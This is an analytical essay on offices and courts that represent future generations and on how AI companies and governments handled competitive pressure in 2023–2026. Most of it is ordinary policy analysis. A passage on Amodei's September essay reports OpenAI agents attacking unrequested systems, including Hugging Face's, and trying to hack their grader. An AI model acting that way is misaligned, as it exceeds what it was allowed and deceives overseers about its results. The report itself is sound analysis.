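Hungary's parliament voted almost unanimously in 2007 to create the post of Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations. *The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact* (Tóth Ambrusné, 2010), written by a legal adviser in the new office, describes how this happened. The environmental group Protect the Future had campaigned for the post for years. It won over all five parties partly because each wanted good publicity after a leaked speech showed that the prime minister had withheld budget figures before an election. One party objected to the expense, so the supporters agreed to abolish the post of deputy civil rights commissioner.

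Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, began a six-year term as Hungary's ombudsman for future generations in May 2008. He had a staff of 35, including 19 lawyers, and a 2009 budget of 267 million forints, about $1.3 million. His mandate covered only the environment, because it rested on the constitutional right to a healthy environment. Within that field he had more power than Hungary's other three ombudsmen. He could enter premises and read documents without a court's permission, ask for the suspension of official decisions that threatened irreversible damage, and call on anyone to stop harming the environment. If they refused, he could go to court.

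By the end of 2009 he had received 422 complaints and completed 97 investigations. Many complaints were about noise, smells and traffic. Many others were about town plans, and most of those came from environmental organisations, which objected to shrinking green areas or to officials who had not properly involved the public. These cases were close to his purpose, since a town plan can shape land use for generations.

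The Hungarian government planned to build a military radar on Tubes, a hill inside the zone protecting the drinking water of Pécs, a city of 160,000 people. A court in Budapest ruled that a special military law, which relaxed the building rules, took precedence over water protection. Fülöp, the Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations, asked the Supreme Court to review the judgment, and the court annulled the construction licence, according to his office's *Comprehensive Summary of the Report of the Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations* (2010). The defence minister then said that the radar would not go on Tubes. Residents had been protesting and suing for years, so Fülöp was not the only cause of this outcome.

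Hungary's commissioner for future generations failed more often when a project had investors or a ministry behind it. At Szerencs, next to the Tokaj vineyards, officials rejected his objections to a straw-burning power plant, and a court sided with the officials. His criticism did not change the 2010 state budget. The law entitled him to help prepare Hungary's negotiating positions in the European Union, but the government did not send him the documents.

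In January 2012 a new constitution merged the four ombudsmen into one Commissioner for Fundamental Rights with two deputies, one of them for future generations. The deputy can advise, take part in inquiries and propose that the commissioner open a case or go to the Constitutional Court. Neither office inherited the right to sue polluters. Fülöp had challenged the merger in the Constitutional Court, but the case passed to the new commissioner, who did not pursue it. In the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Interview with new trustee Dr. Sándor Fülöp* (2016), he recalled an attempt to abolish his office altogether, which hundreds of civic and religious organisations resisted.

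The deputies have kept some influence. In 2018 the Constitutional Court cited arguments the deputy had submitted when it rejected a law that would have let people drill wells and pump groundwater without limit. Krajnyák adds that Fülöp had seldom used the powers that were lost in 2012. But the deputy no longer has the right to sue, which can make a polluter more willing to negotiate even when it isn't used.

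### Wales: a duty to explain

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 sets seven national goals and requires public bodies, from ministers to local councils, to consider the long-term effects of their actions. It also created a commissioner, whom the Welsh Government appoints. Sophie Howe was the first, and Derek Walker succeeded her in 2023 and will serve until 2030, according to *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026) from the commissioner's office, Future Generations Wales.

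The commissioner's main formal power, set out in section 20 of the Act, is to review how a public body works and make recommendations. The body must publish a reply explaining why it rejects any of them. Howe used this power twice, and the office lists another review, *Project Ynni* (2026). In *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues report that accounting rules prevent the office from saving money from one year to the next to pay for such reviews. Someone who had worked closely with the commissioner told them that the office "doesn't have the power to stop things from happening".

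Yet supporters credit the Act with stopping a motorway. The government had planned to spend £1.4 billion on a 22.5-kilometre relief road for the M4 around Newport. Howe argued that the road was incompatible with the Act and that better public transport would do more for the quarter of Welsh families without a car. In June 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it, although a planning inspector had recommended building it. He confirmed that the Act had been important, but his decision letter gave two grounds, cost and damage to wetlands, and treated either as sufficient. He might therefore have cancelled the road without the Act, but cost alone doesn't explain why the government has since stopped treating new roads as the default answer to congestion.

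Official reviews have been less enthusiastic. The Auditor General for Wales found in 2020 that public bodies were applying the Act in places but not consistently. In March 2026 a committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, reviewed the Act's first decade in *Fit for the Future?* (2026). It found that few people knew of the Act and that public bodies still let short-term budget pressure override long-term thinking, according to the Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026). The committee, with members from four parties, wanted the next government to reform the Act before the 2030 election.

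The Caerphilly Observer reported that witnesses had told the committee the law lacked enforcement power and had a laughable budget. Mick Antoniw, a former counsel general who had examined the original bill, warned that it could become a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise". Some of Averchenkova and colleagues' interviewees wanted the commissioner to be able to take public bodies to court, and wanted parliament instead of the government to appoint the commissioner.

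They also expected the May 2026 election to test how much support the office still had. Five months later, the new government was preparing an announcement on the M4. Price (2026) reports in *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans* that Walker urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards". The Act had not permanently settled the question of the road, and a public warning was the strongest step Walker could take immediately.

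### Finland: a committee that studies technology

Finland's parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993 and later made it permanent. Its 17 members are elected politicians, often senior ones, supported by a small secretariat. The government regularly reports to parliament on the country's long-term prospects, and the committee examines the report and responds. The committee also assesses how new technologies could change society. It seldom handles bills and cannot delay them.

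Its best-known technology study, from 2018, assessed 100 technologies that could transform society by 2037, including many uses of AI. Researchers scored each by how fast it was developing and how widely its effects would spread. In 2021 members held a hearing with characters generated by GPT-3, an early large language model, though this was more a demonstration than an inquiry into the model's risks.

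The committee looks at technologies in the early stage of Collingridge's dilemma, when they are still easy to change. It can tell ministers what may be coming, but it cannot make them act. No law or project is best known for having changed because of the committee. Its influence is easier to see abroad. Parliaments in Chile, Kenya and Uruguay have formed similar bodies, and the committees have held world summits since 2022. The two most recent, in Uruguay and Chile, dealt mainly with digitalisation and AI. At the Chile summit, in January 2025, participants recommended requiring governments to report regularly to parliament on their long-term plans, as Finland's does.

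### Germany: a court that protected later freedom

In 2019 Germany passed a climate law that required emissions to fall by 55% from their 1990 level by 2030. It left the path after 2030 for the government to decide later. Several young people, among them the activist Luisa Neubauer, complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled partly in their favour in March 2021. The judges reasoned as follows:

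1. The constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, also for future generations. Parliament had given this duty a content by accepting the Paris Agreement's limit on global warming.
2. The limit leaves a finite amount of carbon dioxide. A government advisory council had put Germany's remaining share at 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020, less than ten years' emissions at the rate of 2019.
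3. The law allowed Germany to use up most of that amount by 2030.
4. Almost everything people do still causes some emissions. If little of the budget remained after 2030, the state would have to restrict people's freedom suddenly and severely.
5. A law that permits high emissions now therefore already affects later freedom, and parliament must spread the burden fairly over time.

The court let the 2030 target stand but gave parliament until the end of 2022 to regulate the years after 2030. Parliament acted within about two months of the ruling's publication and went further than the judges had required, raising the 2030 target to 65% and moving the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. The episode shows how much a binding ruling can achieve when an election is near and the public supports it. In 2024 parliament loosened the law by dropping binding yearly limits for each sector of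 the economy.

The winning complainants were young people already living. The court held that unborn people do not yet have individual rights that anyone could enforce, and it treated the duty to them as a general obligation of the state. The argument about freedom therefore covers only the lifetimes of young people alive today and would not by itself protect anyone in 2226.

Hungary's Constitutional Court ruled similarly in June 2025. It struck down the country's 2030 climate target and held that lawmakers must weigh the interests of present and future generations equally, according to Drilled, a climate news outlet. Parliament had until 30 June 2026 to replace the law.

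A lawyer could try to extend the German reasoning to AI by arguing that a state that allowed a system later governments could not switch off would be using up their freedom to decide. But the German judges had a number to work with. There is no agreed figure for how much AI capability a society can safely build, so a court could not easily say when a government had used up too much of that freedom.

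### The UN declaration and what came after

In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations as an annex to its Pact for the Future. Governments promise in it to consider future generations in their decisions, but the declaration is not binding and creates no office. They took note of a proposal for a special envoy for future generations and agreed to review progress at a meeting during the Assembly session that starts in 2028. A 2013 proposal for a UN High Commissioner for Future Generations had also not been carried out when Krajnyák wrote ten years later.

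The visible results so far are small. Averchenkova and colleagues report that a California county has endorsed the declaration and plans to appoint a local representative, and that the Canary Islands have signed a declaration on future generations. The European Union made one of its commissioners responsible for fairness between generations in 2024, but the Commission's president had promised this before the UN vote. A 2023 law in the Balearic Islands provides for a commission, which still did not exist when Averchenkova and colleagues wrote in 2026.

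In a survey of six countries, including the United States and India, more than 75% of respondents supported institutions of this kind, so public opinion is not the main obstacle. However, respondents did not have to give anything up to express their support.

### Do governments remove the bodies that can obstruct them?

The Israeli and Hungarian cases suggest a pattern, in which governments tolerate an office for the future as long as it cannot get in their way. The five bodies compare like this:

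| Body | Could it hold up a decision? | Best-known result | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's commissioner, 2001–2006 | Yes, by asking for time | Helped to prepare the pensions law | The Knesset abolished it |
| Hungary's commissioner, 2008–2011 | Yes, through the courts | Helped to stop a military radar on Tubes | The new constitution reduced it to a deputy post |
| Wales's commissioner, since 2015 | No, but public bodies must reply | Argued against the M4 relief road, which the first minister cancelled | It continues, and a Senedd committee wants a stronger law |
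| Finland's committee, since 1993 | No | Studies of new technologies | It continues, and other parliaments have copied it |
| Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, since 1951 | Yes, its rulings bind parliament | Forced a change to the climate law | It continues |

Of the four bodies created to represent the future, the two that could obstruct lost their position and the other two survived. This is weak evidence that the power to obstruct put them at risk. If two of the four had failed for reasons unrelated to their powers, there would still be a one-in-six chance that they were the two strongest. If we include the German court, which is stronger than either and is in no danger, the two that failed are among the three strongest of five, and the chance of that is three in ten.

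Weak bodies also disappear. President Bill Clinton's Council on Sustainable Development, which could only give advice, ended in 1999 after six years. The British government closed its Sustainable Development Commission, an adviser and watchdog with no power to block anything, in 2011 to save money. Including these two cases would make the pattern less convincing, though adding New Zealand's environment commissioner, an investigative office that has survived since 1986, would strengthen it.

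The reasons people gave at the time are better evidence than the count. In Israel, members of the Knesset said the commissioner had too much authority over their work, so the explanation fits well. It fits less well in Hungary, where the new constitution merged all four ombudsmen, including three who had nothing to do with future generations. Defenders of the merger argued that separate ombudsmen would interpret the law differently and conflict with each other. But wanting a simpler structure doesn't explain why nobody received the right to sue polluters.

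A more plausible hypothesis is that a body with real power lasts if the people it obstructs cannot easily remove it. The Knesset could abolish its commissioner by an ordinary vote. Hungary's governing parties had the two-thirds majority they needed to write a new constitution alone. In Germany, neither government nor opposition could change the constitution without the other, and in December 2024 they agreed to write the main rules about the court into it. The court also protects many other interests, so its support extends beyond people who care about the distant future. The same test applies to private arrangements such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects directors of the company. Five public bodies are too few to establish the hypothesis, but it fits all three that had the power to obstruct.

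### Whether any of them has faced a claim of necessity

The Tubes radar is the only one of these cases in which a government invoked military need and lost. It shows that an office for future generations can win against a defence ministry, at least with the help of a court and angry residents. But the dispute was about where to put a radar, not whether Hungary should have one. In July 2015 a NATO radar began operating at Medina, in the south of the country, and the defence minister announced that Hungary's control of its airspace was complete (D&T's *NATO radar starts operation in Hungary* (2015)). Hungary went without better coverage for some years, and no rival gained a lasting advantage.

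Elsewhere, the law or the ministries kept these institutions from examining security matters. Israel's commissioner could not see documents that a minister considered too sensitive, and defence is outside the Welsh Government's responsibilities. An office judging a necessity claim about AI would need to know how far a rival had got and how dangerous an unreleased model was, and such exemptions cover exactly that information.

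The German court addressed the argument that others will go ahead anyway. Germany causes only about 2% of the world's emissions, so its cuts achieve little if other countries do nothing. The court held that the state may not excuse itself by pointing to other countries' emissions. It reasoned that climate protection depends on countries trusting each other to act, so Germany must keep its promises and avoid giving others a reason to break theirs. This reasoning is sound in an assurance game but weaker in a prisoner's dilemma, and a country that cuts emissions first does not risk military defeat.

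Wales may produce a case closer to AI. In *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*, Walker asks for a pause on new data centres. The British government wants more of them to keep up with other countries and has chosen sites in Wales for what it calls AI growth zones. The commissioner cannot impose a pause, so the outcome will depend on whether ministers and councils give more weight to his reasons than to the investment.

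The countries that have created such offices may also face the fewest claims of competitive necessity. Averchenkova and colleagues found that most are small or young democracies. One interviewee thought this was partly because such countries have fewer contentious matters, such as foreign policy, to complicate the work. Neither the United States nor China has a national office of this type. There is therefore little evidence of how one would fare in a government that believed it was in a race.

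None of these bodies plans two centuries ahead either. The Finnish government's reports to parliament have typically covered the next 5 to 15 years. Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) opens with a letter from an imaginary ten-year-old living in 2050, who could be the grandchild of people working in the office now. Fülöp defended a short view on practical grounds. He thought that people alive today have a stronger responsibility for the near future because they share responsibility for later times with the generations in between. This division is reasonable for noise, traffic and town plans, which later generations can correct, but it gives them no protection against decisions they cannot reverse.

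## Frontier AI, 2023 to 2026: what companies and governments did under competition

The Welsh commissioner can ask for a pause on AI data centres but cannot order one, whereas an AI company can pause its own work at any time. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause under certain conditions, and in 2026 it replaced that promise with one that depends largely on its competitors.

### A promise to pause, and its replacement

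Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The rules required Anthropic to introduce stricter safeguards if a model gained a dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and to pause the training of more powerful models if those safeguards weren't ready. The October 2024 rewrite kept the commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards.

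The promise had exceptions from the start. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. That is close to Walzer's supreme emergency. The 2024 version set a lower bar. Anthropic might relax its safeguards if another developer crossed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

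Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer commits to following the industry-wide recommendations unless others do too. It argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose the chance to do safety research. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The first premise of the necessity claim, that rivals will go ahead anyway, was therefore a forecast here.

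Besides competition from rivals, Anthropic (2026), in a post published the same day, blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Waiting for results therefore revealed little, though the tests fell behind partly because the company kept building new models.

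An appendix sets out what Anthropic promises in relation to its competitors. It applies to "highly capable" models, which in the February version meant models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
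| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | To match or exceed those competitors' safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The promises to delay cover the two cases in which delay would set Anthropic back least. In the first, Anthropic has a large enough lead to delay, and in the second, everyone else is careful too. Neither promise covers a close contest with at least one careless rival, which is the case people have in mind when they make the necessity claim. The second promise is also harder to trigger than it may seem, because it requires strong evidence about every competitor. If there are five competitors and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of obtaining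 that evidence about each, it has a 33% chance of obtaining it about all five.

A conditional promise can still be worth making, because in an assurance game a player who will hold back if others do gives them a reason to hold back too. But this works only if the others can tell when the condition is met, and under this policy Anthropic itself decides whether the evidence is strong enough.

Critics of the revision worried that danger could now build up gradually without any single moment that forced a company to stop, as Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Time magazine. Anthropic partly answered this in April by adding that it might pause in other situations too. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company would "strongly consider" doing so. The same document describes the April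 change as mostly a clarification, and Anthropic could consider a pause, decide against it and still keep its promise.

The new policy requires more openness than the old one. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it concludes that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to its rivals, it must compare its precautions with theirs and list what it has done to encourage regulation. Anyone at the company who argues that competition makes going ahead necessary must therefore put the argument in writing, and outsiders can check some of it.

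### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat rivals

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and by 2025 both had clauses about competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its February 2025 version, notes that some precautions do society little good unless all relevant developers take them, and that its own adoption may depend on whether others do the same. The three differ in what happens when a company doesn't know how careful its rivals are:

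| | What releases the company from stricter precautions | Conditions | If rivals' conduct is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Nothing has to; the duty to delay begins only with evidence about rivals | Publish a comparison with rivals if they are part of the justification | No duty to delay |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm the change, admit the adjustment publicly, add no meaningful risk of severe harm, stay more protective than the rival | Stricter precautions still apply |
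| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar precautions | None listed | Open |

OpenAI's clause is the strictest on paper because whoever wants to relax the rules bears the burden of proof. Its weakness is the last condition, since a company that stays slightly more protective than the most careless developer will still lower its safeguards as that developer does, and so will any other company that uses the same rule.

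OpenAI's 2018 charter had taken the opposite approach. It promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as an example of what might trigger this. The clauses written later cover only less careful rivals, not one that might be both ahead and more careful.

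### The September call to slow down

By the summer of 2026, according to the policy researchers Fist and Khan, more than 1,300 employees of the American frontier companies had signed an open letter asking their government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the letter.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group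 could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise forbid such agreements.
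3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei's response to the claim that delay achieves nothing depends on when the delay happens. He thinks the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models can be misaligned in ways that researchers can study, so he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on that work. Option value is large when knowledge arrives during a delay, as he expects here. He gives no figure for the reduction in risk, and nobody has measured how much a year of research improves safety.

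His plan is also meant to avoid the premise about second place rather than refute it. If all the American companies slow down together, none loses its position to another, and he expected a coordinated slowdown to preserve the American lead over China too. Whether it would preserve that lead depends on how large the lead is and on whether export controls keep working.

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, both responded favourably. Phifer (2026) reports in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* that the four biggest AI laboratories have endorsed slower development. Like Hassabis's and Amodei's answers about a pause in January, this support is weak evidence, because praising restraint commits a company to nothing and a company that trails the leader gains when everyone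 slows down.

### The replies from Washington

The American government had treated AI as a race since at least July 2025, when its action plan described the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" (quoted in Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). On 8 September 2026, four days before Amodei's essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter" and there would be "no day after tomorrow" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

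Taken literally, Bessent's statement makes L, the loss from coming second, unlimited. Any chance of losing the race would then justify any finite risk. But human extinction would also leave no day after tomorrow. If both losses are unlimited, their sizes cancel out, and the choice depends on how much slowing down raises the chance that China wins compared with how much it lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Bessent did not estimate either change.

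Speaker Mike Johnson responded to Amodei the day after the essay appeared. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," he told CNN, as quoted in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026). Phifer reports that Johnson also said the companies could halt their work at any time, and that he would recall the House for a vote "if we had a solution". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, likewise suggested that the laboratories should pace themselves without government.

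These positions are hard to reconcile. If a legal moratorium would let China overtake the United States, so would a voluntary halt of the same length. In Johnson's defense, companies can resume work faster than Congress can repeal a law. But a company that stops voluntarily has no assurance that its American competitors will stop too, which was the reason Anthropic gave for abandoning its pledge. The companies' disagreement about which safeguards they wanted gave Johnson a better argument, since legislators can hardly write a rule that its supporters can't specify. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, drew the opposite conclusion and called for decisive action to slow development.

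Bessent's own position softened within days. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Scoop* that the administration had flatly rejected calls to slow down, but that Bessent was open to talking to China about "avoiding shared risks". International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) reports that by early October he was criticising AI "alarmism" while conceding that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable. Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* that the United States also planned to propose such a system to Beijing.

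In November Bessent described a dialogue in which the US and Chinese governments would exchange methods for testing models before release and tell each other about serious incidents. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Bessent's conduct fits the view that losing the lead would be very bad but that some dangers are worth managing together. A government that cared only about keeping its lead would have little reason to share its testing methods with its rival.

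### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term that Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that companies should set up:

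1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that break into systems on their own.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

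The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves, though the text leaves room for later laws. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he also planned a ten-member board to oversee AI safety. None of the four layers limits the speed of development. The third resembles the first step of Amodei's plan, but the accord has no equivalent of the other two steps. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed the accord and called it "a start", while Sacks treated the companies as having accepted responsibility for safety.

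The accord may still matter in a race, because no company falls behind by taking precautions that all the others take too. But each company can see only its own controls. Without a regulator to compare them, a company that suspects the others of cutting corners has as much reason to do the same as it had before the accord.

Karpf had attacked this kind of arrangement twelve days earlier. He accepts that Amodei believes what he writes and agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but argues that an industry cannot regulate itself when so much money is at stake. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent for embedded evaluators, have power because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators invited by a company have neither advantage. Karpf adds that entry-level staff at Anthropic can earn around $400,000, so evaluators on ordinary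 salaries will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

Some of this can now be tested. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access like that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. This arrangement eases concerns about censorship more than concerns about dependence, because no law prevents Anthropic from ending it. Karpf is also right that the proposals favour Anthropic, which already does much of what it wants the law to require of others. But a rule that helps the company proposing it can still reduce the risk, just as seat belts would have been worth requiring even if the first carmaker to fit them had lobbied for the law.

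### Speed limits in November, and the answer from China

In his November essay, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of frontier AI development in general. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes shielding companies from liability merely because they comply with it.

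The essay also contains the clearest statement by a leading developer that a full stop is impossible. Amodei calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and developers can build it safely. The last two reasons would apply even if Anthropic had no competitors, so his case against a pause rests only partly on competitive necessity.

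He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is hard to reconcile with the February policy's reasoning that a careful developer who stops alone may leave the world less safe. The two positions are consistent only if he thinks careful developers should stay in the race when they can reduce the danger, but achieve nothing by staying when nobody can.

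Anthropic's voluntary measures show how much competition limits what it will do alone. Amodei proposes that the law impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for new models, while Anthropic has begun with 14 days. If both numbers reflect his honest judgement, the difference of 46 to 76 days is roughly the extra delay he thinks a company can't accept while its rivals are free to continue. The shorter wait may also be only a first step, which is how he describes the voluntary measures in general. Either way, both periods are much shorter than the "extra year or two" in his September essay. Even if no work overlapped, a one-year delay would take at least four 90-day waits or 26 waits of 14 days. Two weeks is also far too short for the kind of laboratory studies that Anthropic found were overtaken by newer models.

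Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with much of the proposed legislation but disputes the strategy behind it. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which a successful and careful company pushes others to copy its precautions, partly because they compete for the same recruits. He admits that staying ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that if even the best current precautions are badly inadequate, spreading them doesn't justify speeding up the field, especially as Amodei concedes that a company can set an example without leading. The dispute depends on how much faster AI advances because Anthropic is near the front and how much safer its example makes other companies' models, and nobody has measured either. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, which would show that it makes sacrifices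 for caution but not that the industry became safer.

Chinese officials had rejected a slowdown from the beginning. Curi and Caputo note that in the week after the September essay, the Foreign Ministry warned against "fear-mongering" and called for AI development that was open to all. In a similar spirit, Gao Wen said in December that development is paramount, and Gong Ke preferred to let evidence and market forces set the pace. Neither relied on the argument that America would go ahead anyway. They emphasised the benefits that a slowdown would forgo. If that is their government's real reason, an American offer to slow down would not by itself change China's course, because China would be slowing to avert a danger that it rates as lower. The offer would matter more if the real reason is fear of falling behind and officials prefer not to admit it.

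### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has one institution designed to resist commercial pressure, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it announced in 2023. The trust exists to serve the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its trustees elect a majority of the board and may not directly own shares in the company, according to Fortune's report on Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public.

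The trustees influence how Anthropic handles its models indirectly, mainly through the directors they choose and through the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the February version of the policy, if a risk report justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals create the danger anyway, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve it. A claim of necessity by management therefore needs the consent of people who don't profit directly from it. Since April the trustees have also been able to request outside reviews of the reports, and they approve the choice of reviewers.

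Because reports come out every three to six months, Anthropic can use a model internally before the trustees see the argument for it. The board approves changes to the policy itself and only consults the trustees on them. The trustees could object to a revision like February's and later replace directors, but they cannot veto it directly.

Fortune reports that the trust has no expiry date but can be amended, so its power could end. When Anthropic announced the trust, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and that the required share would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic didn't publish the percentages at the time. It included the provision so that it could correct a mistake in an untested design.

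Control of the shareholder vote therefore matters. A holding company of Anthropic's seven co-founders has a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the directors whom the trust elects. The founders lose that control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. If an amendment needed 75% of all votes and the founders' share counted, other shareholders could never pass it alone, while the founders would need about half of the remaining votes. The trust would then be much better protected from outside investors than from the founders. That would be a weakness under the test suggested by the Israeli and Hungarian offices, since Amodei is both a founder and the executive whose decisions the trustees would have to obstruct.

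### The time horizons and premises compared

The table shows how far ahead each text or speaker looks and which premises of the necessity claim each relies on. "Not argued" means the text or speaker neither uses nor rejects the premise.

| | Time horizon | The rival will go ahead | Second place is much worse | Delay would not lower the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | 3 to 6 months between reports; models that do two years' research in one | Yes, as a forecast | Yes, because careless developers would lead | Yes, if one company delays alone |
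| OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses, 2025 | None given | Only if rivals are seen to be less careful | Not argued | Yes, if one company is careful alone |
| Bessent, 8 September | Unlimited | Implied | Yes, without limit | Not argued |
| Amodei, September | 6 to 12 months to serious danger; 1 to 2 years of extra time | Yes, if democracies stop alone | Yes | Rejected |
| Johnson, 13 September | None given | Yes | Yes | Not argued |
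| White House accord | The training and use of each model | Not argued | Not argued | Not argued |
| Amodei, November | Waits of 14 to 90 days | Yes | Yes | Rejected |
| Gao Wen, December | None given | Not argued | Not argued | Not argued |

Amodei's longest horizon is five to ten years, the period in which he expects AI to cure most major diseases. Nobody in the table gives a figure for harm to people in 2226 or uses a discount rate. These omissions make no difference to much of the dispute. If a slowdown prevented $300 billion of damage a year from now, that benefit would be worth $280 billion today at a discount rate of 7% and $294 billion at 2%, so an official who cared nothing for later generations would have almost the same reason to support the slowdown as one who did.

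A longer time horizon matters for irreversible harms, but the speakers apply it selectively. Bessent treats a Chinese victory as permanent but says nothing comparable about losing control of an American system. Amodei treats both as grave. The Anthropic policy comes closest to a longer view with its request that developers show their systems won't "irreversibly" raise the odds of a later catastrophe, but it gives no weight to the generations who would live with the result. No document states how many years the "long term" in the Long-Term Benefit Trust's name covers.

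### What public documents can and cannot show about motives

Companies and officials publish these documents to persuade someone, and the audience affects the contents. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list even remote risks in a prospectus because investors can sue over omissions, so a company that thought extinction almost impossible might include the same warning.

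A company's published call for pacing is weak evidence that it wants to slow down. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that the company is sincere. If a sincere company would publish such a call 90% of the time and an insincere one 60% of the time, publishing it raises the probability of sincerity only to 60%. Now suppose the company instead does something expensive that a sincere company would do 30% of the time and an insincere one 5% of the time. Starting from the same even odds, the probability rises to 86%. These numbers are invented, but they show why observers should give more weight to actions that an insincere company would have little reason to take.

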